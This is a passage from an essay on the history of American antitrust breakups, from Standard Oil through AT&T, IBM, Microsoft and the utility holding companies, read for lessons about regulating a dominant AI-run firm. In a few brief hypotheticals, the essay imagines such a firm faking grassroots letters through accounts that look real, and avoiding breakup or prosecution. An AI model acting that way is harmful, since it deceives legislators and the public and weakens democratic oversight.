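Whether Standard's dominance was lawful depends partly on the date. No federal antitrust statute existed when its share reached 90%, and White remarked that the common law had never prohibited an individual from creating a monopoly. The trial judges disregarded what Standard did before 1890, except as evidence of its later purpose and effects. But Standard kept its position through a trust that Ohio's highest court declared void, rebates that Congress had banned, and a holding company that violated the Sherman Act.

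Scholars still disagree about how much the alleged misconduct contributed to the company's success. The most notorious charge was that Standard used predatory pricing, cutting its prices in one area until local competitors failed. The economist John McGee (1958) challenged this in an article on the trial record. According to Crandall (2001), in *The Failure of Structural Remedies in Sherman Act Monopolization Cases*, McGee concluded that Standard had gained its position by buying large numbers of rivals, not through predatory pricing. Buying a smaller rival may well be cheaper than a price war, in which the larger firm loses money on far more barrels.

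McGee did not deny that Standard might have excluded competitors by controlling transport, so his argument does not clear the company. Crane (2012), in *Were Standard Oil's Rebates and Drawbacks Cost Justified?*, records that railways gave Standard rebates from 1868, and in some later years also paid it drawbacks on its competitors' oil. In the company's defence, Econlib (2013) argues that the rebates compensated Rockefeller for facilities he had paid for, which saved the railways money. The Cato Institute's *Reappraising Standard Oil* adds that railways commonly gave rebates to shippers of many goods, and that the South Improvement plan never took effect.

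The point about South Improvement is weak, because the Cleveland refiners sold to Rockefeller while they still expected the plan to go ahead, at prices they thought too low. Drawbacks are even harder to defend. A discount on Standard's own oil could reflect a saving that Standard had made possible, but it is odd for a railway to pay Standard whenever it carries a competitor's oil. Econlib suggests that Standard's investments also lowered the cost of rail transport for its competitors, and that the drawbacks repaid Standard for this benefit, but Crane found that exclusion explained the arrangements better than cost savings did.

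Granitz and Klein's *Monopolization by "Raising Rivals' Costs"* (1996) offers an explanation of Standard's dominance that does not rely on predatory pricing. Refineries were fairly easy to build, but only a few railways carried oil out of the producing regions. The railways wanted to fix their rates, but each could gain traffic by secretly undercutting the others. Standard made such undercutting pointless. According to an older Cato Institute article, only Standard shipped enough oil from enough places to move its business away from a railway that had cheated and restore the agreed shares of traffic.

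The railways paid for this service with rebates and drawbacks, and they charged other refiners high rates. This kept new refiners out and helped Standard buy the existing ones. Standard could then sell refined oil at a monopoly price and buy crude at a depressed price. Granitz and Klein found that Standard's pricing power disappeared whenever the railway cartel broke down, which suggests that its refineries alone did not give it a monopoly. Lamoreaux accepts their account and adds that a refinery much smaller than Standard's could operate just as cheaply.

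If this is right, Standard ran a cartel for the railways while competing with other refiners, and the government had real misconduct to prove.

### Dividing the company

Standard's legal structure made it fairly easy to break up. Its New Jersey parent company mostly owned shares in other companies that already had their own names, charters and property, so nobody had to divide a refinery or find a buyer for one. In *United States v. Standard Oil Co. of New Jersey* (1909), the U.S. Circuit Court for the Eastern District of Missouri barred the parent from voting its shares in the subsidiaries or controlling them in any other way, and barred the subsidiaries from paying it dividends. The court allowed the parent to distribute the subsidiaries' shares to its own shareholders in proportion to their holdings, so an investor with 1% of Standard would receive 1% of the parent's stake in every subsidiary.

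The decree also barred the companies from recreating the combination through trustees or through agreements on prices or quantities. Historians usually count 34 successor firms, made up of the parent and 33 former subsidiaries. Crandall counts 38, the number of corporate defendants in the decree.

The judges in Missouri had given Standard thirty days to dissolve and had ordered the defendants to stop trading across state lines until the dissolution was complete. The Supreme Court thought a halt in the oil trade might seriously injure the public, so the Circuit Court's supplemental decree in *U.S. v. Standard Oil Co. of New Jersey* (1911) lifted the trading ban and gave the company six months from 21 June. The country already depended on Standard so much that judges would not risk shutting it down even briefly. This dependence did not prevent the breakup, but it ruled out the most forceful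 measure available, a mild form of the problem that the too-late view describes.

Neither the Court's opinion nor the decrees fined anyone, although some popular summaries say that the Court fined Rockefeller and other individuals. The government recovered only its legal costs. The individual defendants could keep their wealth and receive shares in all the new companies.

### What the breakup changed

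Standard was losing ground well before 1911. Large oil discoveries in Texas, Oklahoma, Kansas and California after 1900 allowed companies such as Gulf, Sun and the Texas Company to build their own pipelines and refineries beyond Standard's control. Crandall collected these figures for Standard's share:

| Percentage held by Standard or its successor firms | 1899 | About 1911 | 1920 |
|---|---|---|---|
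| US refining | 82 | 64 | 50 |
| Refining in the East | 87 | 80 | 78 |
| Refining in the Mid-Continent and Gulf | – | 39 | 33 |
| Kerosene sales | 85 | 75 | – |
| Gasoline sales | 85 | 66 | – |
| Fuel oil sales | 85 | 31 | – |

The US refining figures are not quite comparable, because the first two measure capacity and the last measures crude oil consumed. Even so, the decline in market share after the breakup looks like a continuation of the earlier trend. Crandall puts the decline at 2.0% a year before 1911 and 2.7% a year after. He was consulting for Microsoft when he wrote, shortly after a judge had ordered the company's breakup, so he had a professional interest in showing that breakups fail. However, the market shares he uses come from a standard history of the industry.

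These figures support the markets-first view, but government action may also have helped Standard's new competitors. The historian Joseph Pratt argued in 1980 that Texas antitrust law had stopped Standard from extending its power to the Gulf fields. Crandall replies that a Texas law cannot explain what happened in Oklahoma or California.

Crandall also tested whether the breakup affected crude oil, using annual data for 1889–1917 and controlling for national income, electricity production and the growth of the western fields. He found no statistically significant effect on price, and output may even have been slightly lower afterwards. But only six of those years came after the dissolution, and the First World War affected more than half of them, so a moderate benefit would have been hard to detect. He lacked the annual data to run the same test on gasoline and kerosene, the products customers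 bought.

The successor firms had little opportunity or reason to compete at first. Ten were refiners located far apart, and each kept the property it already held. Standard of California had extensive pipelines and its own sales network, while Standard of Kansas had neither. The firms also had the same shareholders, and an investor who owned part of every firm would gain nothing from a price war between two of them. This remained true until enough shares had changed hands for the firms' ownership to diverge.

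Investors do not seem to have expected the breakup to do much either. Malcolm Burns used share prices to test their expectations in *The Competitive Effects of Trust-Busting* (1977). If investors had expected the case to end Standard's monopoly profits, its shares should have fallen relative to the market and stayed down. Crandall reports that Burns found the shares fell in 1906, when the government announced its suit, but rebounded by more after the Supreme Court's decision. Burns concluded that investors saw the decree as benign.

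Crandall repeated the analysis with monthly data. Using data from before the suit, he estimated the usual relation between Standard's return *r* and the Dow Jones average's return *R*: *r* = α + β*R* + *u*, where *u* is the part of Standard's return that the market does not explain. The excess return in a later month is the actual return minus the return predicted from this relation.

| Event | Excess return in that month | Cumulative, six months |
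|---|---|---|
| Suit filed, November 1906 | −10.9% | −5.8% |
| Trial court's decree, November 1909 | −3.8% | +1.6% |
| Supreme Court's decision, May 1911 | −2.0% | −4.1% (four months) |

Together the three events cost shareholders about 8%, which is very little for the destruction of a monopoly. *Titan Agonistes*, a 2004 study of the case's effects on wealth, found no statistically significant abnormal returns around the main events. Crandall offers an alternative reading, that Standard had no monopoly profits to lose in the fast-growing western markets.

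The value of shareholders' stock rose 47% in the year after the breakup, against 7.6% for the Dow Jones average, according to Nader's *'Trustbusting' Helps Consumers*. Rockefeller's personal fortune tripled after the Court's order, according to *Titan Agonistes*. The breakup may not have caused these gains, since Americans were buying cars and demand for gasoline was rising quickly, but it did not make the owners poorer.

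Share prices and oil prices also don't measure everything that had worried people about Standard. Rockefeller and his associates no longer had a single company through which to direct the whole group's money, and 34 separate boards may have found it harder to act together in politics, though none of these studies measures whether it was harder. In 1953 the government accused some of the successors of working together, in a new monopolisation case against Standard Oil of New Jersey and other companies. The New Jersey and New York companies eventually became Exxon and Mobil, which merged in 1999.

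### American Tobacco and US Steel

Two weeks after the Standard Oil decision, the Supreme Court ruled against the American Tobacco Company, which made 86% of American cigarettes. The remedy went further than the one for Standard. The trial court approved a plan that divided the cigarette business among three competitors, whereas Standard's breakup only separated existing companies. American kept about 37% of national production, Liggett and Myers received 28%, and Lorillard 15%. These companies sold to the same smokers from the start, so distance did not keep them from competing. Yet in 1946 the Court upheld the criminal convictions of American, Liggett and Myers, and R.J. Reynolds for conspiring to monopolise the industry.

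US Steel avoided a breakup. The banker J.P. Morgan had formed it in 1901 from companies that made about two-thirds of the country's steel, and Taft's administration sued to dissolve it in October 1911. In *United States v. United States Steel Corp.* (1920), the Supreme Court ruled for the company by four votes to three. The majority held that neither "mere size" nor unused power is an offence under the Sherman Act. US Steel had met with its competitors to keep prices up but had stopped before the suit, and the majority took the meetings as a sign that it could not control prices alone. Its market share had fallen to about 40%, and competitors testified that it had treated them well.

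The company's chairman, Elbert Gary, was a former judge who avoided price wars and kept on friendly terms with other steelmakers, partly to stay out of trouble with the government. An AI system running a large firm could do the same, and under the rule of reason prosecutors would have little to use against it.

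## The Bell System, IBM and Microsoft

Standard Oil, American Tobacco and US Steel all grew by combining separate companies. Firms that grow mostly by themselves, as an AI-run firm might, are targeted for breakup much less often. Crandall examined 423 monopolisation cases from 1890 to 1996 that the federal government had won or settled. Of these, 63 ended in a dissolution or a divestiture, which is a forced sale or spin-off of part of a business. In 43 of the 63, the defendants had coordinated with other firms, and another 17 centred on mergers and acquisitions. Only three involved a single firm accused of neither. In those three cases, the Kansas City Star newspaper had to sell its broadcasting stations, IBM had to sell some of its capacity for making punch cards, and AT&T, the parent of the Bell telephone system, had to give up its local telephone companies.

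Crandall adds United Shoe Machinery as a case that came close to a breakup. The company took 85% of the revenue from American shoe machinery when the government sued it in 1947. The trial judge refused to break it up in 1953 because it made everything in one factory and he saw no good way to divide it. In 1969 it had to give up about a third of its shoe-machinery manufacturing, as the American shoe industry began a steep decline. A judge might find it just as hard to divide a company whose operations all depended on one AI system.

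### Why the government accepted a telephone monopoly

AT&T's first monopoly rested on patents and was legal. After Alexander Graham Bell's original patents expired in 1893, independent telephone companies opened in many cities. AT&T competed with them on price and often refused to connect them to its long-distance lines, which were the best in the country. Many of the independents sold out to AT&T.

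Theodore Vail, who became AT&T's president in 1907, argued that the whole country should have one telephone system, run as a public utility. The argument had some merit, because a telephone is worth more when it can reach more people, and a business in a town with two unconnected networks had to pay for both. Vail also bought control of Western Union, the telegraph company, and this attracted the Justice Department's attention.

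AT&T avoided a lawsuit by offering concessions. In a December 1913 letter, known as the Kingsbury Commitment after the vice president who wrote it, the company promised to sell its stake in Western Union and to connect independent companies to its long-distance lines on certain conditions. It also promised not to buy other telephone companies if federal regulators objected. President Wilson, despite his campaign against the trusts, said he admired the company's attitude.

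The letter left most of AT&T's power intact. The company did not have to connect its local networks to those of local rivals or deal with any other long-distance carrier. It also kept Western Electric, the subsidiary that made its equipment. The government took over the telephone networks during the First World War but gave them back in 1919. In 1921 Congress exempted telephone mergers from antitrust law, and by 1934 regulators had approved 271 of AT&T's 274 requests to buy other companies. AT&T then controlled about 80% of local lines and the only national long-distance network. That year Congress created the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to regulate interstate service.

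This history supports the no-response view quite well, except that AT&T had to accept regulation in exchange for its monopoly. Regulators could set its prices, but they had also approved nearly every acquisition that made it so large.

### The 1949 suit and the free patents

AT&T's local companies bought most of their equipment from Western Electric, so other manufacturers had few buyers. Regulators also suspected that Western Electric charged too much, since a regulated company can usually pass its costs on to its customers. In 1949 the Justice Department sued to separate Western Electric from AT&T.

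It did not succeed. Under a 1956 consent decree, AT&T kept Western Electric but had to stay out of businesses other than regulated communications, so it could not sell computers. It also had to license all its existing patents royalty-free. The concession was valuable because AT&T's research arm, Bell Laboratories, had invented the transistor and much else that was useful outside telephony.

Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, compared follow-on inventions that built on Bell's free patents with those that built on closely matched patents belonging to other companies. Follow-on innovation rose by 17%, mainly because of young and small companies. In the version published in 2020, however, the lasting increase occurred only outside telecommunications. The likely reason is that a small company with a free Bell patent could sell a new product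 to a radio maker or a hospital, but could not sell a telephone exchange to AT&T's local companies, which bought from Western Electric.

So the 1956 decree helped other industries a good deal but left the telephone monopoly in place. However, *Injunctive Relief in Sherman Act Monopolization Cases* (Crandall, 2004) reviews ten behavioural remedies, including AT&T's and IBM's, and concludes that some achieved nothing beyond their own cost and others probably harmed consumers. The two assessments conflict less if most of the decree's benefit went to people other than telephone customers.

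### The 1974 suit and the divestiture

By 1974 the Bell System had a million employees and revenue equal to 1.7% of American GDP. In 2020, Apple's revenue was 1.3% of GDP and Alphabet's was 0.9% (Watzinger and Schnitzer, 2022, *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation*). Bell had over 85% of local service, about 85% of long-distance service and 82% of the market for telephone equipment.

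Competition had begun in long distance, partly by accident. To keep home telephone lines cheap, regulators had shifted some of the cost of local networks onto long-distance calls. This pushed long-distance prices far above the cost of carrying the calls, so a new company could easily charge less. From 1969 the FCC allowed new companies to sell private lines to businesses. One of them, MCI, started offering ordinary long-distance calls in 1974 without permission. The FCC was supposed to restrain AT&T, but it defended AT&T's monopoly by trying to stop MCI, until the courts overruled it.

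AT&T still controlled the wires into people's homes, which every competitor needed. In November 1974 the Justice Department sued under section 2 of the Sherman Act, with three main accusations:

- AT&T had kept rival long-distance carriers from connecting to its local networks.
- It had refused to connect telephone equipment that Western Electric had not made.
- Its local companies bought most of their own equipment from Western Electric.

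The case made little progress until Judge Harold Greene took it over in 1978, and the trial began in 1981. The Defense Department and others in the Reagan administration continually pressed William Baxter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division, to settle. He refused and promised to litigate "to the eyeballs". According to Watzinger and Schnitzer, he believed that regulation itself had given AT&T a reason to exclude competitors. A company that cannot raise its local rates can still profit from its local monopoly by using it to favour its own long-distance service and equipment. In *Trinko*, the Supreme Court later treated regulation as a reason for antitrust judges to hold back, nearly the opposite of Baxter's conclusion.

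After Greene had heard the government's evidence and rejected AT&T's attempt to end the case, the two sides reached a settlement, which they announced on 8 January 1982. The divestiture took effect on 1 January 1984. It divided the Bell System as follows:

| Business | Owner after 1984 | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Local telephone service | Seven new regional companies, the "Baby Bells" | Had to give every long-distance carrier equal access; could not sell long-distance service between regions or make equipment |
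| Long-distance service | AT&T | Had to compete for customers |
| Equipment (Western Electric) | AT&T | Lost its guaranteed buyers |
| Research | AT&T kept Bell Laboratories, but part became Bellcore, which the regional companies owned jointly | – |

The breakup was meant to separate the part of the business that was still a monopoly from the parts that could become competitive. A Baby Bell that sold no long-distance service had no reason to give MCI a bad connection. In return, AT&T was freed from the 1956 restrictions and could sell computers, but its computer business failed.

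Under the settlement, Greene's court acted as a telephone regulator for twelve years, alongside the FCC and the states. The regional companies filed 35 to 40 exemption requests a year in the first eight years, and by 1993 the average pending request was about four years old, according to Crandall. The judge had to decide what counted as "manufacturing" and, once the internet arrived, at what point a local connection became a long-distance one. A court supervising the pieces of an AI-run firm would have to settle similar arguments in an industry that changes much faster.

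### What happened to innovation

Competition grew quickly after the divestiture. AT&T's share of long-distance revenue fell from 90% in 1984 to 65% in 1990 and 45% in 1997. The former Bell companies bought 92% of their equipment from Western Electric in 1982 and 58% in 1986. Long-distance prices fell, though local rates rose faster than inflation as the old subsidy shrank.

Many people worried about Bell Laboratories, whose researchers had won several Nobel Prizes. Watzinger and Schnitzer tested whether American innovation suffered, using patents by inventors living in the United States. They counted a group of technologies as related to telecommunications if Bell had received at least five patents in it between 1965 and 1974, the ten years before the suit. They compared the 232 groups that qualified with 6,144 closely related groups in which Bell had patented little or nothing. Both sets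 fell within the same 75 patent office subclasses.

Their method, called difference-in-differences, compares how much the two sets changed. If *T* is the yearly number of patents in the telecommunications groups and *C* the number in the comparison groups, then

effect = (*T* after 1981 − *T* in 1981) − (*C* after 1981 − *C* in 1981).

Subtracting the change in *C* removes anything that affected both sets equally, such as a general rise in patenting. The calculation is valid only if the two sets would have moved together without the breakup. They moved together between the start of the suit and the announcement of the breakup, when the estimated difference was −1.4% and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

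To estimate what Bell's own patenting would have been without the breakup, Watzinger and Schnitzer used a weighted average of other companies whose patenting had followed Bell's before 1982. The average was 49% IBM, 40% Kodak and 11% General Electric. They used a different mix for Bell's most cited patents.

| Outcome | Change | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Telecommunications patents, 1982–90 | +19.0% | 7.0% to 31.1% |
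| The same, without Bell's patents | +20.8% | 7.7% to 34.0% |
| Patents by Bell and its successor firms | −107 a year (about −24%) | −148 to −67 a year |
| Bell's patents in the top tenth for later citations | +16 a year (about +37%) | +13 to +19 a year |

The overall increase was 1,065 patents a year, or 2.6% of all patents granted to American inventors. Bell and its successors patented less, but they produced more of the patents that later inventors cited most. Firms that already held patents accounted for 63% of the increase, and over half of it came from firms already working in the same subclass. Many capable companies had apparently been kept out until then. Inventors also worked on a wider range of technologies.

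One explanation is that a monopolist has little reason to invent a product that would replace something it already sells. The engineer Clarence Hickman built an answering machine at Bell Laboratories in 1934. AT&T's management kept it secret, fearing that people would make fewer calls if they thought someone might record them.

Patents are an imperfect measure, because companies facing new competitors may patent inventions they would once have kept secret. But research spending also rose, from about 4% of telecommunications companies' sales to about 6% in 1983. Other changes could also have increased patenting, since Congress created a specialised patent court in 1982, and software patents and new rules for data services had arrived shortly before. When Watzinger and Schnitzer left out software and data patents, the increase was still 16.1%. The breakup may also have drawn engineers away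 from neighbouring fields, which would reduce patenting in the comparison groups and exaggerate the effect. The estimate for Bell itself could be distorted because the government dropped its suit against IBM on the day it settled with AT&T. If IBM patented more freely afterwards, comparing Bell with its stand-in would overstate Bell's decline.

Watzinger and Schnitzer then applied a similar method to Standard Oil and found that patenting in oil-related fields rose by 14.9% after the 1911 breakup. This result deserves less weight because of how they identified those fields. Early patent records are incomplete, so they looked for the word "oil" in the titles or owners' names of patents from 1931 to 1940. A field that had grown since 1911 for any reason, such as the spread of cars, was more likely to contain such a patent and so to count as oil-related. Still, the finding is a reason not to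 judge the breakup entirely by oil prices and market shares.

In ProMarket's *When Considering Breaking Up Big Tech We Should Look Back to AT&T* (2023), the two economists wrote that a breakup can be enormously costly and makes sense only when the benefits are large and no cheaper measure would achieve them.

### Was the breakup necessary?

Crandall thinks a cheaper measure was available. His 2001 study of structural remedies found little sign that breakups had raised output or lowered prices. After the big Hollywood studios were forced to sell their cinemas after 1948, for example, ticket prices still rose much faster than other prices over the next two decades, although television was also drawing audiences away. The one exception he found was AT&T, where competition and productivity both clearly improved after the breakup.

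But he attributes the improvement to the equal-access rule, which required local companies to change their switches so that customers could reach any long-distance carrier as easily as AT&T. The FCC could have ordered this years earlier without a breakup. His evidence comes from Canada and Britain. Canada opened long distance to competition in 1992 and imposed equal access, but let Bell Canada keep both its local and its long-distance business. New companies had 35% of the market by mid-1999. Britain opened its market in the mid-1980s without requiring equal access, and British Telecom still held about 73% in 1998.

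Crandall emphasises that American competitors reached 35% only in 1990, sixteen years after MCI started, but ten of those years came before the 1984 breakup. After it, they took about six years, roughly as long as in Canada. This supports his main point, since Canada got much the same result without a breakup, but it gives no reason to think that the breakup slowed competition. Two of Canada's largest new carriers operated under the AT&T and Sprint names, so Canada may have benefited from an industry that had developed in the United States.

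His argument is weaker for the equipment that telephone companies bought for their own networks. An equal-access rule governs how a local company treats MCI's calls, but it does not stop the company from buying its switches from its own subsidiary. The change of ownership better explains the fall in purchases from Western Electric. Equal access and divestiture were parts of one decree, so we cannot tell from Watzinger and Schnitzer's patent figures how much each contributed.

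The FCC did not order equal access when it had the chance. Crandall himself describes the AT&T case as an antitrust success that corrected an earlier failure of government. A better regulator might have made the breakup unnecessary, but the FCC was trying to shut MCI out of the market. This history is not very encouraging for anyone hoping to regulate a dominant AI-run firm instead of breaking it up.

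### The Baby Bells recombine

The Telecommunications Act of 1996 replaced the decree, and the successor firms soon began to merge. Southwestern Bell, renamed SBC, bought Pacific Telesis in 1997 and Ameritech in 1999. In 2005 it bought AT&T, its former parent, and took its name. The new AT&T bought BellSouth the following year. Bell Atlantic merged with NYNEX in 1997 and became Verizon in 2000 after merging with GTE, a telephone company from outside the Bell System. Qwest bought US West, the remaining one of the seven.

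The mergers did not rebuild the old monopoly. AT&T had already spun off Western Electric as part of Lucent, so the new AT&T no longer made its own equipment. Customers could also choose a mobile phone or a cable company, so owning the local wires mattered less than it had in 1974. The breakup seems to have worked because it kept the pieces separate for twelve years, which was long enough for competing telephone companies to establish themselves.

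### IBM and the thirteen-year lawsuit

IBM faced an antitrust suit before computers became its main business. The government sued in 1952 over its dominance of tabulating machines, which sorted and counted punched cards. IBM settled in January 1956, within a day of AT&T. The settlement required it to give up part of its card-making capacity unless its share of the card market fell to 50% by 1962, but its share was still 53%. By then customers were replacing tabulating machines with electronic computers, and IBM soon dominated that market too.

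In January 1969 the government sued again, accusing IBM of monopolising the computer industry. Baxter dropped the case thirteen years later, on the day he announced the AT&T settlement. No court had ordered IBM to do anything. By Crandall's account, IBM by then no longer sold any product it had offered in 1969. Minicomputers had taken part of its market, and it was struggling to catch up with Apple in personal computers. He concludes that competition wore down IBM's position during the case. He cites a book on the case whose lead author, Franklin Fisher, had been IBM's chief economic witness, so this account comes largely from IBM's side.

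Others, including the law professor Tim Wu, think the lawsuit had more effect than it seemed to. IBM had been including software and services in the price of its computers, which left independent programmers with little to sell. In June 1969, five months after the government sued, IBM announced that it would charge separately for much of this, and an independent software industry grew up. When IBM launched its personal computer in 1981, it bought the processor from Intel and the operating system from Microsoft, and it let Microsoft sell the same system to other manufacturers. Wu argues that IBM was reluctant to take over a new market while under such close legal scrutiny.

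The timing fits, but each decision also has an ordinary business explanation. Software was becoming expensive to write, which gave IBM a reason to charge for it. The personal computer team was in a hurry, and buying finished parts saved time. There is no comparison group, as there was for Bell's patents, to show what IBM would have done without the lawsuit. Small computers would probably have weakened IBM anyway, but the lawsuit may have affected how much of the new market IBM left to others.

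IBM is the best example in this history for the markets-first view, but Microsoft became dominant in its place. Manufacturers copied IBM's personal computer, and nearly all of the copies needed Microsoft's operating system. By the late 1990s, Microsoft supplied more than 95% of the operating systems for computers of this type.

### Microsoft and the causal-link test

Most software ran only on Microsoft's Windows, so customers wanted Windows, and programmers wrote for it because customers had it. Netscape's web browser threatened this advantage. If programmers could write applications that ran inside a browser, it would matter much less which operating system a computer used. Microsoft responded by giving away its own browser, Internet Explorer, which was legal. It also used its contracts to stop computer makers from removing Internet Explorer or promoting Netscape, and made deals with internet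 providers that kept Netscape away from their subscribers.

The Justice Department and a group of states sued Microsoft in May 1998. Judge Thomas Penfield Jackson found that the company had broken the law, and on 7 June 2000 he ordered it to split in two. One company would own Windows and the other everything else, including Office and the browser. He suspended the order while Microsoft appealed.

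In June 2001 the federal appeals court in Washington unanimously agreed that Microsoft had unlawfully protected its Windows monopoly. But it threw out the breakup order because Judge Jackson had held no hearing on the disputed facts about the remedy and had not properly explained his choice, and because the court had rejected some of his other findings against the company. It also took him off the case for giving secret interviews to reporters about it.

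The appeals court also explained what a judge should consider before ordering a breakup, and this has mattered more than the fate of Jackson's order. It distinguished between two questions about cause and effect:

1. To decide whether a firm broke the law, a judge need only find that its conduct seemed reasonably capable of contributing significantly to its monopoly. Nobody can reconstruct a world in which Netscape was left alone, and the firm that created the uncertainty should bear the risk of error.
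2. To justify a breakup, the judge needs clearer evidence that the unlawful conduct really did create or preserve the monopoly. Without it, the usual remedy is an order to stop the conduct.

Judge Jackson never found that Microsoft would have lost its monopoly if it had behaved lawfully. The appeals judges only inferred a connection between its conduct and its continuing dominance, which was enough to hold the company liable but perhaps not enough to break it up.

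The causal-link test, which judges have since had to apply to Google, is more cautious than the Supreme Court's earlier language. Under the test, a firm can lose the case and avoid being broken up because it gained most of its power legally. A Department of Justice chapter on monopolisation remedies quotes the Court's earlier premise that adequate relief should "break up or render impotent the monopoly power" that violated the Act, which, read alone, suggests that a firm that loses will normally be broken up.

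An AI-run firm could benefit from this rule even if it sometimes broke the law. Suppose it held 95% of a market because its products were far better than its rivals', but it had also signed a few illegal contracts that kept customers from trying a rival. A court could cancel the contracts and punish the firm if it signed more. To break it up, the government would have to show that the contracts, and not just the better products, had done much to keep it dominant, which would be harder to show the better the firm was at its business.

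Judges had mostly ordered breakups of firms formed by mergers, but Microsoft argued that it was a unified company with no obvious line along which to divide it. The appeals court also told the new trial judge to consider that argument.

She never had to rule on a breakup, because in September 2001 the Justice Department, now under the Bush administration, announced that it would no longer seek one. Two months later it settled for restrictions on Microsoft's conduct, which let computer makers promote rival browsers and required Microsoft to share technical information with other software companies. By then Netscape had lost most of its users. The restrictions lasted until 2011, when Windows still ran on the great majority of personal computers, although many people had started doing their computing on phones running Apple's or Google's software.

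## Acting against firms that broke no law

Every American breakup described so far began with a claim that the company had broken the law, but a no-fault breakup requires no such claim. A legislature can ban a type of corporate structure from a set date, and every firm with that structure must then change it, regardless of how the firm grew. Democracies have rarely used no-fault breakups.

### The electricity pyramids

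In the 1920s a handful of holding companies came to control most of America's private electricity supply. Between 1929 and 1932, sixteen holding-company systems produced 76.4% of the electricity from privately owned plants, and three produced 44.5%, according to *The Regulation of Public-Utility Holding Companies* (1995), a report by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets. The federal government hardly regulated utilities. States regulated the local companies but had little power over owners based in other states, and the Supreme Court had ruled in 1927 that states could not regulate wholesale sales of power across state lines.

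The holding companies formed pyramids, in which a company at the top controls a second layer of companies, which control a third, and so on. Each layer raised much of its money from bonds and non-voting shares, so a small block of voting shares was enough to control it. Suppose every company gets half its capital from bonds and half from voting shares, and the company above it buys just over half of the voting shares. The company above then controls it with about a quarter of its capital. In a chain of *n* such companies, the investor at the top needs only about (1/4)ⁿ of the capital of the company at the bottom. This is 25% for one company, about 6% for two and 0.4% for four. In 1931, people controlled five of the largest real pyramids with common stock worth less than 1% of the assets.

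Holding companies owed fixed interest on their bonds whatever they earned, and many could not pay it during the Great Depression. Between 1929 and 1936, 53 went bankrupt, and another 23 defaulted on their interest and asked creditors for new terms.

The Senate had asked the FTC to investigate in 1928, before the crash. The investigation took seven years and filled 101 volumes. The FTC found that some holding companies charged their own subsidiaries for engineering and management at profits of 50% to over 300% of cost, and electricity customers ultimately paid these charges. It also found that 151 companies had marked up the value of their assets by a combined $1.4 billion.

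Some companies in the industry had committed these abuses, but the Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935 required a company to restructure because of how it was organized, whether or not it had committed any of them itself.

### The "death sentence" and the telegrams

Franklin Roosevelt wanted to abolish most of the holding companies. According to the encyclopedia entry *Public Utilities Holding Company Act*, his advisers wrote a clause that would let the SEC force the companies to give up their utility subsidiaries within five years. Opponents called the clause the "death sentence". The bill reached Congress on 6 February 1935, and the Senate narrowly passed it on 11 June.

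The industry then put enormous pressure on the House. Time reported that Howard Hopson, who ran the billion-dollar Associated Gas and Electric system, spent $1 million lobbying against the bill. HistoryNet describes a five-week campaign and quotes a Roosevelt biographer who thought few if any measures had ever provoked such an outcry. The House voted down the death sentence by wide margins on 2 July and again on 1 August. Its own version would have regulated the holding companies but left them almost intact.

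Much of the outcry was fake. Senator Hugo Black, who led an investigation into the lobbying, obtained the telegraph companies' records and showed that private citizens had paid for only three of some 15,000 telegrams sent to Congress, according to the U.S. Senate's *Hugo Black Lobby Investigation*. The telegraph manager in one Pennsylvania town testified that a utility's representative wrote the messages himself and signed them with 1,300 names from the city directory, according to the wire report *Utility Companies*, preserved by Papers Past. Black's methods were heavy-handed. His committee obtained people's tax returns and searched millions of telegrams, and the press and the courts eventually turned against it.

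An AI-run firm could run a campaign like this for much less money and without a city directory. It could word each letter differently and send them through accounts that looked real. Black caught the utilities because somebody had paid for each telegram at a counter and a clerk had kept the receipt.

The two chambers compromised in August. A holding company could keep one "integrated" system, meaning connected plants and lines in a region small enough for local management, and sometimes additional systems nearby. It had to give up the rest, along with businesses unrelated to its utilities. The Act also limited the number of layers of holding companies above the utilities. Roosevelt signed the Act on 26 August, less than seven months after its introduction.

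### Seventeen years of enforcement

The industry announced that it would challenge the Act in court 17 days after it passed, according to the SEC Historical Society's *Chasing the Devil Around the Stump*. It had good reason to expect to win, because the Supreme Court had struck down milder regulation. The government therefore avoided an early ruling on the "death sentence" clause. It fought its first case over a clause that *Time* called harmless, and the SEC then waited before asking companies for breakup plans.

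The Supreme Court upheld the registration requirement in 1938, and most holding companies registered that year. It did not rule on the death sentence until 1946, in a case brought by the North American Company. The delay helped the government, because by then Roosevelt had appointed most of the justices, including Hugo Black. The Court rejected the company's claims that Congress had no power over its shareholdings and that the order took its property unfairly. The justices also noted that the studies behind the Act had been exhaustive.

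Some companies tried to escape in the meantime. Byllesby & Co. moved its shares of Standard Gas, a large utility holding company, into a trust run by three of its own long-serving officers, then asked the SEC to rule that it no longer controlled Standard Gas. It later replaced the officers with two trustees whose ties to Byllesby were less obvious. The SEC was not convinced and gave Byllesby 60 days to sell or register, according to Time's *Penalty for Holding*. Standard Oil had avoided Ohio's 1892 judgment for years by similar means, but in the 1930s a permanent agency supervised the whole industry and could reject a manoeuvre without starting a new lawsuit.

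The SEC had largely finished restructuring the industry by 1952. The best figures on what changed come from Hamdani, Kosenko and Yafeh (2020), in *Regulatory Measures to Dismantle Pyramidal Business Groups*, who compare the United States with Japan, South Korea and Israel. A business group, in their sense, is a cluster of companies under common control. The American numbers are from an earlier study that two of the three co-wrote, and they cover groups in every industry:

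| Year | Companies belonging to groups | Groups' share of non-financial corporate assets |
|---|---|---|
| 1926 | 791 | 27.5% |
| 1932 | 1,506 | 55.2% |
| 1937 | 1,245 | 46.2% |
| 1940 | 1,012 | 45.4% |
| 1950 | 321 | 9.3% |

Only two utility groups remained in 1950, each with two layers. But the Act cannot explain most of the decline, since most groups were not in utilities. Of the companies that left groups or closed between 1937 and 1950, 13% were on the SEC's lists for restructuring. Among those listed on a stock exchange, the share was 35%.

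Hamdani and his colleagues give much of the credit to a tax. From 1935, the government taxed dividends each time one company paid them to another, unless the parent owned more than 85% of the subsidiary. If the tax rate is *t*, a dollar of profit that passes through *n* layers shrinks to (1 − *t*)ⁿ dollars. At an illustrative rate of 10%, an owner four layers up would receive 66 cents. The tax made tall pyramids expensive, so nobody had to order a breakup. A 1940 law also made it harder for investment companies to manage the firms whose shares they held. Antitrust cases played only a small part.

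In 1938 Franklin Roosevelt told Congress that the antitrust laws were inadequate, and that democracy was unsafe if people let private power grow "stronger than their democratic state itself".

The table also shows how slowly all this worked. In 1940, five years after the Act, the groups still held 45% of non-financial corporate assets. The government could safely wait, because an electricity company's owners could not become much more powerful while the SEC reviewed their plans.

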